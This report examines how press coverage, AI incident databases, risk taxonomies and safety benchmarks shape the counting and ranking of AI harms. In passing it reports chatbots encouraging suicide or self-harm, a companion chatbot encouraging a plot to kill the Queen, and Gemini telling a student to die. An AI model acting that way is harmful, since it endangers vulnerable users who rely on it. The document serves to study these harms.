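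As with police killings, a careful search of the news could find more suicides after conversations with chatbots than official statistics record, because the death certificate does not mention the chatbot. But an officer who shoots someone is usually known to have been there, whereas a conversation with a chatbot may remain undiscovered on a locked phone.

Even a perfect search of the news would find few unfair rejections by hiring software, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. A second news-based list would miss the same cases, so capture-recapture could not reveal that they were missing.

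## How the press covers AI risks

Researchers cannot calculate representation ratios for AI harms without an independent count of those harms, but they can measure which AI risks the press covers most. They can then check whether the ranking stays the same with different countries or categories, whether risks with little coverage later caused harm, and whether AI caused the events that articles link to it.

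### Six countries and seven kinds of risk

Allaham and colleagues downloaded 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, found negative impacts of AI in 12,385 of them and summarised each impact in a sentence. It then sorted each of the 36,793 summaries into one of the seven domains of the MIT Risk Repository.

The researchers checked samples of this work by hand and found the summaries sound for 48 of 50 articles. On 300 impacts they had sorted themselves, the model's average F1 score was 0.90. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false ones. The lowest-scoring domain, at 0.76, was human-computer interaction, which covers overreliance on AI, unsafe use and loss of human control over decisions.

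The table shows the percentage of articles in each country that mention each kind of risk. It excludes articles that mention no negative impact, and one article can count towards several kinds of risk.

| Domain | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 | 36.1 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 | 33.1 |
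| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 | 20.1 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 | 19.1 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Privacy and security | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| *Number of articles* | *7,983* | *2,114* | *1,255* | *561* | *266* | *206* | *12,385* |

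The first domain is very broad and includes job losses, inequality, concentration of power, weak regulation and data centres' energy use. The second covers deliberate misuse, such as fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks.

In every domain except privacy and security, coverage differed between countries by more than chance would explain. Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's high figure for socioeconomic risks may reflect the importance of social justice there. The figure may also reflect one newsroom's habits, because the Daily Maverick published 148 of the 206 South African articles. The Jerusalem Post similarly published 190 of the 266 Israeli articles.

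### Opposite complaints in one category

Allaham and colleagues also grouped the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Outlets rated as right-biased mentioned misuse in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-biased outlets, and discrimination and toxicity in 36.1%, compared with 24.9%. Left-biased outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental risks more often, in 36.7% of their articles compared with 25.7%.

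Both groups therefore gave discrimination more space than the American average of 20.2%, but they complained about different things. Right-biased outlets objected that Google's Gemini had shown "the founding fathers as people of color" and that ChatGPT's answers favoured the left. Left-biased outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

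The articles on misuse were just as divided. The right-leaning press feared that the government would "make AI woke", while the left-leaning press feared that someone would use AI to "push far-right agenda on social media". A regulator who counted these articles together would find strong support for acting on misuse but no agreement on what to do. Stricter content moderation, for example, would address many of the left's complaints and aggravate many of the right's.

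A shared label can cover different hazards even where there is no political disagreement. In the system safety domain, left-biased outlets wrote about guardrails that users could easily break, while right-biased outlets focused on human extinction and loss of control. The domain's total is therefore a poor measure of concern about either topic.

Politics may explain less of the difference between outlets than it appears to. The moderate-right group covered socioeconomic risks most, at 40.2%, but more than nine-tenths of its articles came from Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business. In the right-biased group, over half came from Hot Air, a political blog, and NewsBusters, a site that criticises the media for liberal bias. The 14.5 percentage-point gap between the two groups could easily reflect the difference between business reporting and political commentary.

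### Risks missing from a policy taxonomy

A companion study by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, covers 27 countries. It extracted 47,731 negative impacts from 16,312 articles. It started from the AIR taxonomy, a list of risk categories that other researchers had compiled from eight government and 16 company policies.

Two of the researchers read 1,060 of the summaries and created a new category whenever an impact did not fit the list. The 16 new categories include environmental damage, existential threats, overreliance, harm to mental and emotional health, authoritarian use of AI and damage to journalism. Researchers already knew about most of these risks, and the MIT Risk Repository has entries for overreliance and environmental harm. But a safety test built from the AIR taxonomy alone would have missed them, so the news was useful for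 finding gaps.

Ranking the risks was harder. The researchers combined the old and new categories into 12 groups and asked GPT-4o to sort the remaining summaries. Its average F1 score was only 0.60, so they reported results for just the six groups in which it had found at least 70% of the relevant cases:

| Group | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, political manipulation |
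| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Overreliance, emotional harm, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech |
| Existential | 7.2% | Loss of control, extinction |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use, mining |

Cognitive risks rank third partly because system and operational risks, such as security flaws and unsafe autonomous operation, are missing from the ranking. Of the 1,060 summaries that people had sorted, 129 were about system and operational risks and 57 were about cognitive risks. The ranking excludes system and operational risks because GPT-4o recognised only about half of those 129 summaries.

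People judged that 97 of the 1,060 summaries described no negative impact, but the model identified only 5% of these and gave most of the other 95% a risk category. The published prompt also wrongly defines existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone copied the definition of a neighbouring category. The model still found 95% of the existential risks in the sample, presumably by relying on the category's name.

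### Gloomy and cheerful newspapers

A risk that one country's press warns about may hardly be mentioned in another's. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares 8,924 AI articles from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. It uses two language models to extract each story's moral, such as "prudence" or "progress". Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than in the other regions.

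North American newspapers may be more worried about AI in particular or more negative about everything. To check, Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles that were mainly about something else but mentioned AI or matched the search by accident. The models rated 40.8% of the North American ones as negative, compared with 33.1% of North American articles about AI. In the other regions, they rated no more than a quarter of either kind as negative. When Piper and Pearman compared AI articles with the same tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points.

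That adjustment probably removes too much. Under the published instructions, a story is rated on how it presents AI, so an article that warns about AI is negative partly because of the warning. Some of the 10 points the adjustment removed may have reflected real concern about the technology. Still, a researcher who counted warnings in the New York Times and the Times of India would be measuring national habits of journalism as well as risk.

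Political control can affect coverage more than habit does. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study of Chinese state-aligned media that found almost no discussion of risk. This lack of coverage does not show that AI is harmless in China.

The tone of coverage also depends on the subject. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) found that 47% of 498 hand-classified Danish articles about AI in companies were positive. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, found a cautious tone and more interest in current effects than in speculation about the future. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found that coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo between 2020 and 2023 was also more critical than many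 people had assumed.

### The case for news as a supplement

Allaham and colleagues know that news is selective but still recommend it to people who assess AI risks, because they see weaknesses in the usual assessments. Companies have a reason to focus on the problems that are easiest to fix. Outside experts mainly see what their profession has taught them to look for, and most work in rich Western countries. Some harms become visible only to people who use a system or have to live with its decisions, and reporters can interview them.

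News coverage ranks AI risks differently from the research literature. Of the seven risk domains, misinformation ranks last in the documents behind the MIT Risk Repository (46% mention it) but fifth in the six-country news sample. This could mean that experts had neglected misinformation, or that newspapers take a special interest in a problem that threatens their business. Coverage can give assessors a reason to recheck their ranking, but it can't settle which ranking is better.

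The claim that journalists are independent of AI companies also needs some qualification, because even a newspaper that no AI company owns may rely on AI companies for quotations. *Disappointment or hype?* found that articles were more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. Allaham and colleagues mention the technology industry's influence as one possible reason why coverage is so similar across regions.

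Both studies present news as an addition to other evidence and list serious limits. They cover only articles in English and none from Latin America. The six-country study lost more than four-fifths of its selected articles to paywalls and dead links. Four business-minded outlets (Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC) supplied 30% of the remaining American articles, which may have helped socioeconomic risks rank first. The researchers also say explaining national differences would require local scholars. The same team went further in other work by fine-tuning a language model on impacts reported in the news.

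### Changing the country or the taxonomy

Socioeconomic risks rank first across the six countries only because of American articles, which make up 64% of the sample. Without them, misuse would come first, with 36.7% against 34.0% for socioeconomic risks. Socioeconomic risks lead in the United States and South Africa, and misuse leads in the other four countries, though by only 25 articles in Britain. Human-computer interaction comes last in all six.

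Agreement with the 27-country study does not independently confirm these results, because that study uses the same news archive, the same period and nearly the same method. Its download figures for the six countries add up to exactly 31,252, the size of the smaller study's sample, so the smaller sample appears to be a subset that makes up 73% of the larger one.

Because the two studies share most of their articles, differences between their rankings come largely from the categories. The study with seven domains places environmental harm in the most covered domain and overreliance in the last. In the study with six groups, environmental harm is the least covered group and overreliance falls in the third. Someone could therefore choose a taxonomy to show that the press cares about the environment, or that it doesn't.

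Broad categories also get more articles. The socioeconomic domain gets 3.9 times as much coverage as human-computer interaction, but it has six subcategories rather than two, so it gets only about 1.3 times as much per subcategory. This calculation is rough because one article can mention several subcategories, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from how the MIT researchers drew the boundaries.

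Rankings also shift over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides reports in its monitor into 14 themes. Some themes' share of coverage grew, some themes' share shrank, and other themes came and went. Whether coverage of AI incidents is rising overall depends on the measure. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

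One finding holds under most of these changes. Economic effects and deliberate deception get a lot of coverage in every version, and existential risk gets a modest amount. This finding is enough to describe what the English-language press talks about, but not to decide whether privacy should rank above misinformation.

### Chatbots before the lawsuits

Human-computer interaction risks include emotional dependence on AI and reliance on it in a crisis. In October 2024, the last month of the sample, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI in August 2025, and other families followed. A regulator who based its 2025 priorities on press coverage up to October 2024 would have ranked this kind of harm last.

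Human-computer interaction may rank low partly because of how impacts were classified. GPT-4o had to choose a single domain for each impact, and the MIT taxonomy puts harmful advice under discrimination and toxicity. For example, a companion chatbot encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail's plan to kill the Queen before he broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle. The 27-country study lists the case under content safety, although Chail also relied on the chatbot. GPT-4o also made more mistakes in human-computer interaction than in any other domain.

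The press had also covered the hazard. About 1,150 articles in the six-country sample mentioned the domain, and harm to mental and emotional health was one of the risks added to the AIR taxonomy from news coverage. Readers of these articles could have learned that people might become dangerously attached to chatbots, but the subject's low ranking obscured this.

The low number was not necessarily wrong at the time. Far fewer people used chatbots for emotional support in 2022 than in 2025, so light coverage may have matched the harm. Priorities for next year have to allow for growth in use, which past coverage cannot show. Lawsuits are also an imperfect check, since they depend on lawyers and on evidence that families happen to find. The AI Incident Database (2026) warns that clusters in its latest roundup, including chatbot harms, partly reflect what its editors had been researching.

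Failures are also easy to choose with hindsight. The only evidence for the apparent success of misuse, which came second in the six-country sample, is later news coverage. The database's earlier roundup, AI Incident Database (2026), found that deepfake scams were still prominent in reporting in the spring of 2026. A fair test would record the whole ranking in advance and compare it with independently counted losses or injuries.

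### The outages of November 2026

Articles can also link AI to a harm it did not directly cause. On 11 November 2026, email and other Microsoft services failed around the world. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had failures by 17 November.

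The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). Microsoft blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix and said AI had not caused its outage.

AI was in the headlines anyway. Mathis (2026) asked in The Week, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* On the technology site TechRadar, Nield (2026) reported in *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* that AI cyberattacks were not to blame. In December, Fortune published Goldstein (2026), *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, whose summary began by stating that the outages weren't attacks. A keyword search for AI and outages would count all three articles, including the one written to correct the impression that AI cyberattacks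 were to blame.

AI did play an indirect part in at least one failure. AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, did not restart properly after the fixes were installed. If that is right, AI contributed to the NSA outage by helping to improve security, and the same fixes may have prevented more damaging attacks.

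An article count doesn't distinguish this case from one in which an AI system crashes a network, or one in which readers merely suspect that it did. Telling them apart requires comparing each article with a technical account of the fault, and few such accounts were available in November. None of the companies gave the Associated Press further details when it contacted them, so the lack of evidence that AI was at fault was partly due to a lack of information.

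## Audits of AI incident databases and the taxonomies built on them

Editors decide which AI harms become news, and then volunteers or software decide which of those stories become incidents in a database. They can split one harm across several entries or combine thousands of harms in a single entry, so auditors have to check what the entries contain as well as what is missing.

### From article to incident

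Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a web form, and an editor reviews it before it is added. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AIID had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026 and listed 1,460 incidents. Most contributors send in stories they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to cover the foreign press.

The AIID accepts near misses as well as harms. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

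The OECD's AIM uses software to find and classify incidents. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD, AIM takes the events tagged with AI-related terms, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards (in the OECD's narrower sense) or unrelated. The models then classify each article, and the software gives the event the most common label among its articles. For example, an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a possible harm. Finally, the software compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in AIM and merges any that match.

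Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM). By 28 November 2026, AIM listed about 19,438 incidents and hazards combined, which implies some 25 to 30 new entries a day. The OECD puts the daily number at about 10 in one part of its method description and 30 in another. The recent growth fits the higher figure better, unless many of the additions are older events that the OECD has reclassified.

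A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, also relies on public submissions and human review. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that it had 905 entries in May 2024, when the AIID had 657. They point out that some entries, such as one about journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions, would not count as incidents under the OECD's definition.

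### One harm, several entries

AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. If a delivery robot injured a child in March, a regulator published its findings in June and the family sued in September, AIM could list three incidents for one injury. The software may still merge them, but a report about a lawsuit can look quite different from a report about an accident.

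Cases that courts, regulators and journalists keep returning to are the most likely to be split into separate events. Counting events is supposed to remove the effect of repeated coverage, but some of it remains because of the four-day limit.

Composite stories, which describe a pattern or a general danger instead of one event, also add entries. Of 18 entries dated 26 and 27 November 2026, at least ten were hazards, and six of those reported warnings from an AI safety researcher, JP Morgan, the Bank of Japan, Germany's financial regulator, the Estonian government and the Pope. The military use of AI may well be dangerous, but speeches about it, such as the Pope's, can add entries without any increase in the danger.

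AIM's labels are not always consistent. It labelled JP Morgan's forecast that AI could displace 24 million jobs a hazard because the losses had not happened yet. But it recorded an incident when the software company SAP was still considering at least 10,000 layoffs.

Duplicates and composite stories can make up most of an incident count. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

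Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, cleaned the data on a larger scale. They merged all three databases, kept only AIM reports of actual harm and treated later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 appeared only in AIM. AIM had listed 9,218 incidents several months earlier. Some of the difference between the two AIM figures comes from incidents that also appeared in the other databases, and the rest from duplicates and reports without actual harm.

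### One entry, thousands of harms

Some harms are hard to divide into incidents. In the Dutch child benefit scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this is one incident or a separate incident for each family. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and it is also hard to say when the harm ended.

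AIM has the same difficulty, since it counts each entry as one incident regardless of scale. One entry from 27 November covers more than 2,500 AI-generated or manipulated items that circulated during Brazil's elections, including over 1,100 deepfakes. An entry from the day before covers a single manipulated video of Spain's prime minister.

Giving every harm its own entry would soon become impossible. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Listing each image separately would have added more than four times the AIID's contents in one hour. The AIID's editors have instead proposed recording repeated failures of the same system as variants of one incident. This keeps the database manageable, but it makes the number of incidents an even poorer guide to the number of people harmed.

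### Six stages before a harm is counted

Mengesha and colleagues describe how harms reach an incident database as a funnel with six stages. Someone must be able to detect the harm, and someone must recognise that AI contributed to it. A record of the harm must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, which must fit its definition of an incident.

A fatal crash involving a driverless car easily gets into an AI incident database. The role of AI is obvious, the police and a regulator open files, and a local reporter hears about the crash the same day. Volunteers and news-monitoring software are both likely to find the story, and a death fits any definition of an incident.

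Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Each applicant sees only one refusal and may blame the bank's ordinary rules. The bank has the data but no reason to publish it, and no applicant can afford to sue. Even if a local newspaper investigates, a mostly English-speaking group of volunteers may never see the article. The bank eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

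Mengesha and colleagues give no rates for the stages, so the numbers in this table are invented. The table starts with 100 fatal crashes and 1,000 unfair loan refusals and shows how many remain after each stage.

| Stage | Crashes left | Refusals left |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Detection | 100 | 600 |
| Attribution to AI | 95 | 300 |
| Recording | 95 | 210 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 90 | 84 |
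| Capture by the database | 81 | 42 |
| Within the definition | 81 | 38 |

On average, each stage keeps nearly 60% of the refusals that reach it, but fewer than 4% get through all six. The database would contain twice as many crashes as refusals, although refusals were ten times as common. Fixing only one stage would have a limited effect. If disclosure doubled, for example by law, the database would contain 76 refusals, still under 8% of all refusals, and the rise would not mean that harm had increased.

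### Who submits the stories

By May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka, whose audit appears below, note that the top submitters are or were editors of the database. Agarwal and Nene also list the most common sources of its reports. All were American or British, and the top three were the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times.

In the AIAAIC, 47% of entries were about the United States alone and 2.3% were about India, which has about four times as many people. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference in the number of incidents, because Americans adopted many AI systems early. The databases cannot show how much, since their contributors rely heavily on the American and British press.

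The AIAAIC itself appears among the AIID's top submitters, with 25 incidents, which is a further obstacle to any capture-recapture estimate.

### Responses and reports

The founders of the AI Incident Database (AIID) modelled it on aviation safety databases, which helped airlines and manufacturers avoid repeating one another's mistakes. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) agree with critics that the AIID has not done the same for AI, because news articles rarely explain why a system failed. They instead used its 962 incidents to study how companies and lawmakers react.

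Only 48 of the incidents had a report tagged as a public response, meaning that someone responsible had acknowledged what happened. Knowing who was responsible did not make accountability more likely. When a large technology company had both built and operated the system, there were few or no formal responses. The strongest demands for new laws followed incidents with no known developer or operator, most of them deepfakes. Organisations seemed to get more substantial responses than individual users did, though the evidence is tentative. The lack of a company response therefore does not show that the harm was minor.

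Each incident in the AI Incident Database has between 1 and 58 reports attached, with an average of about five. This number counts the articles that someone submitted and an editor accepted, so it doesn't measure press salience. A volunteer might decide that three reports are enough for a story that ran in 500 newspapers, and a contributor interested in the subject of a minor story might submit 20. The database's website has an analysis that uses the reports to study trends in AI journalism, with a warning that the incident counts are incomplete. Anyone who wants to measure an incident's coverage has to search the news itself.

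### Slow harms in a list of events

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, wanted to help policymakers set priorities by measuring which harms occur most often. They manually classified 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. They left out AIM because software compiles it and it defines incidents more broadly.

Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, or 40%. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as women whose faces appeared in deepfake pornography. Where an article did not establish whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed it had. When a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, for instance, they treated the decision as a mistake.

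Li and colleagues warn that their sample probably does not reflect the real frequency of harms. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and the AIAAIC's definition calls it "sudden". Harm that builds up over months or years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, is therefore unlikely to appear. Li and colleagues decided it would be too speculative to treat events as early signs of slow harm, for example by assuming that a copyright violation today might contribute to the devaluation of human artists later. Environmental harm was so rare in their data that they omitted it from one of their comparisons.

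The finding about who is harmed is weaker because the databases cannot record slow harms. Li and colleagues note that several of these, including addiction, isolation and overreliance on AI, may fall mainly on users. If the databases could record them, users might make up a much larger share of the victims.

The numbers for sudden harms are uncertain too. Li and colleagues suspect that sensational subjects such as deepfake impersonation are overreported, while developers have little reason to publicise problems they find in testing. Students and employees who use AI against the rules try to hide it.

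A low count in such a study can mean that a harm is rare, hidden or too gradual to qualify as an incident. Li and colleagues' figures are good evidence that malicious use is a real and varied problem, but weak evidence that it deserves more attention than overreliance.

### Incidents compared with company filings

Researchers can check the databases against company filings, which journalists do not write. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents, each involving a company that had filed both before and after it occurred. They checked whether the filings mentioned the same type of risk as the incident, using a list of 24 types.

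Half of the incidents (950) involved a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include disinformation and damage to the news environment.

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the type of risk in the Gemini case but not in the Turkish one. An investor might worry about lawsuits over a chatbot, but the loss to Turkish readers costs Alphabet little.

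Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, fewer than 2%. The press therefore supplies information that companies leave out, especially about harm to society as a whole. News databases include too few cases of such harm, though still more than company filings do.

Allmendinger and colleagues started with incidents already in the databases, so their comparison could not find harms that companies had disclosed and journalists had missed. They also used a lenient test, counting a general sentence about a type of risk as disclosure even if the company never mentioned the incident. Disclosure has improved, however. The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

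Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of those with matching filings, partly because the records of many misuse cases name no company. OpenAI does not appear among the matches because it was not registered with the SEC, although the databases link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

A database can grow because journalists are writing more about AI in general. One way to allow for this is to divide the number of incidents by the number of all AI events in the news. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents in AIM was rising but their share of AI events was stable. By November, according to AIM's website, the share had fallen.

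Measuring incidents as a share of AI news helps guard against reading their rising count as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous. But a falling share doesn't prove that AI is becoming safer, because the denominator is news about AI rather than use of AI. If companies launch twice as many products and newspapers report every launch, the share will fall even if the products harm as many people as before.

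The OECD describes the changing shares of themes such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks as shifts in attention, and its website calls AIM an "automated media discourse monitor". Both descriptions are more cautious than calling the numbers a measure of harm.

### Taxonomies built from cases and from research

Taxonomies of AI harms can be built from incidents or from existing research. Li and colleagues describe two built from incidents. Lee and colleagues derived types of privacy risk from 321 publicly reported cases, and Raji and colleagues derived types of system failure from 283. Abercrombie and colleagues combined the two approaches in the AIAAIC's taxonomy, which they developed from earlier research and examples of AI use and then tested by having people classify reported incidents.

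The MIT AI Risk Repository is compiled from research. Allaham and colleagues used a version based on 56 earlier frameworks, while the version that Allmendinger and colleagues used combines 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The repository has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. Some subdomains, such as competition between developers that leads to unsafe releases, rarely produce a news story about a particular victim.

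Readers of the totals can't tell when a taxonomy built from news cases lacks a category. A taxonomy built from research may include that category even if few or no cases fall under it. The 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched covered 22 of the repository's 24 subdomains. The other two are still listed, so readers can ask why they are empty.

Environmental harm has a category in the taxonomy but few recorded incidents, so a regulator who sorts the categories by number of incidents will place it near the bottom. A better list of categories cannot correct this, because the cases still come from the news. The regulator needs another source for the frequencies, such as measurements of energy and water use.

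Research taxonomies can miss categories too. Li and colleagues started with categories from two earlier taxonomies but found a harm missing from both, which they called "overburdening ecosystems". Magazines had received so many poor AI-written stories that some closed their online submission forms.

News cases also influence how finely a taxonomy divides harms. Li and colleagues started from two taxonomies that each treated a privacy violation as a single harm. They turned it into a category and filled it with the types that Lee and colleagues had found in incidents. They also added several failures related to how people use AI, because their data contained so many. A subject with hundreds of reported cases can end up with detailed subcategories, while one with three cases gets a single category. The detail makes the first subject look more complex and important, although it partly reflects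 which subjects reporters have covered.

Even the choice between two existing categories can depend on the reporting. Under the rules that Allmendinger and colleagues used, a fabricated political video counts as malicious use if a campaign, a state or a named political group produced or spread it, and as misinformation if it spread on its own and nobody identified a source. The same video could therefore change category if a newspaper traced its source.

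### The case for using the databases anyway

The people who run the databases know about these problems. McGregor, who started the AIID, is one of Mengesha's co-authors, and they write that news-based databases "remain the primary record of AI harm". Specialised sources such as crash reports are usually more representative, but most harms have no such source. News databases cover many kinds of harm and describe individual cases in detail. Mengesha and colleagues also argue that even if a database counts some incidents twice, it probably still gives a reasonable minimum count for most harms, because so many incidents go unreported.

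The defence that incident databases give a minimum count works well for common, hidden harms. AIM's 77 entries about chatbots and self-harm contain many duplicates, but they are still far fewer than the millions of harmful conversations that Mengesha and colleagues estimate took place. The defence is weaker for rare harms that get a lot of coverage. If driverless cars kill ten people and later articles about those deaths bring the total to 30 entries, the count is three times too high and can't be a minimum. Removing duplicates and composite stories first would let readers treat the counts as a minimum with more confidence.

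Journalists can report some harms only if a company publishes the data. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed how many of its users have conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent, which reporters could not have counted because the conversations are private. The disclosure led to an entry in the AIID. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many cases of harm the AIID's matching entries represented. The estimate rose from 2 for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, almost entirely because of this entry and another composite one.

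By May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. The databases could therefore hold a large number for OpenAI and none for Google, even if Gemini's users were in just as much danger. Ranking companies by these entries would penalise OpenAI for publishing its figure and give Google a reason not to publish one.

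## Benchmarks and models built from news

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing AI models. A safety benchmark might measure how often each model complies with 1,000 requests for help with harmful tasks. Some researchers build such tests from incidents in the news, so past coverage affects which future models look safe. Others train models on news. The coverage is then an alignment target, which is the data or standard that a model learns to match.

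### Where news enters a benchmark

News coverage can shape a benchmark's categories, its choice of test items, its severity scale and the weights in its total score.

A benchmark can find only the kinds of failure its categories cover. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They chose these six because each had documented cases in which a chatbot had contributed to the harm. This criterion excluded any disorder that no journalist or court had yet connected with a chatbot.

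Categories from other sources have different gaps. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) takes its categories from laws and official frameworks, and 17 of its 31 clauses come from the United States. Categories chosen this way can omit risks that newspapers already report, as the 27-country study found.

Even a benchmark with good categories can be skewed by the choice of test items. For *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers reviewed more than 700 incidents involving chatbots and similar systems, mostly from the AIID, social media and major news sites. They kept only 68 conversations because they needed all or much of the exact wording. This requirement favours failures that a user found strange or funny enough to post as a screenshot.

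*RealHarm* also rates severity partly by press coverage. An incident counts as high severity if, for example, it gets negative coverage in major international media, and as medium if the coverage is only local or specialised. Including publicity makes sense because the scale measures damage to the company that runs the chatbot. It would be a poor measure of harm to users, because a chatbot that gave a thousand people bad medical advice without anyone noticing would score low.

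Weights determine how much each category contributes to a benchmark's total score, and they can be implicit. If a benchmark contains 800 items about fraud and 200 about overreliance on AI, and reports the overall failure rate, fraud counts four times as much. A researcher who samples items in proportion to news coverage therefore also weights the categories by coverage.

Explicit weights are easier to examine. OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, ranks the top ten risks for applications built on language models. Its 2026 list gives a weight of 0.75 to a vote by practitioners and 0.25 to incident data. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) found that the rankings from these two sources agreed only weakly. The agreement score was about 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the margin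 of error included zero. With so little agreement, the choice of weights strongly affects the final ranking.

Very little of OWASP's incident data is news. Of the 6,639 incidents that Lambros and Wilson classified, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities and only 342 from the AIAAIC, whose entries read more like journalism.

Different public records would also produce very different weights. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared US federal court opinions in AI cases with incidents in the AIID. Intellectual property made up 28.8% of the opinions, but the closest incident category had only two incidents (0.2%). Discrimination and unequal performance made up 14.9% of incidents, while similar subjects made up 4.7% of opinions. A benchmark weighted by court opinions would give much more weight to copyright than one weighted by incidents, perhaps because copyright holders can afford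 to sue.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, model A fails 2% of fraud tests and 10% of overreliance tests. Model B fails 6% and 4%. Each model's total score is its weighted average failure rate, so lower is better.

| Weight on fraud | Weight on overreliance | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.6% | 5.6% | A |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.2% | 5.2% | Neither |
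| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.0% | 5.0% | B |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 8.4% | 4.4% | B |

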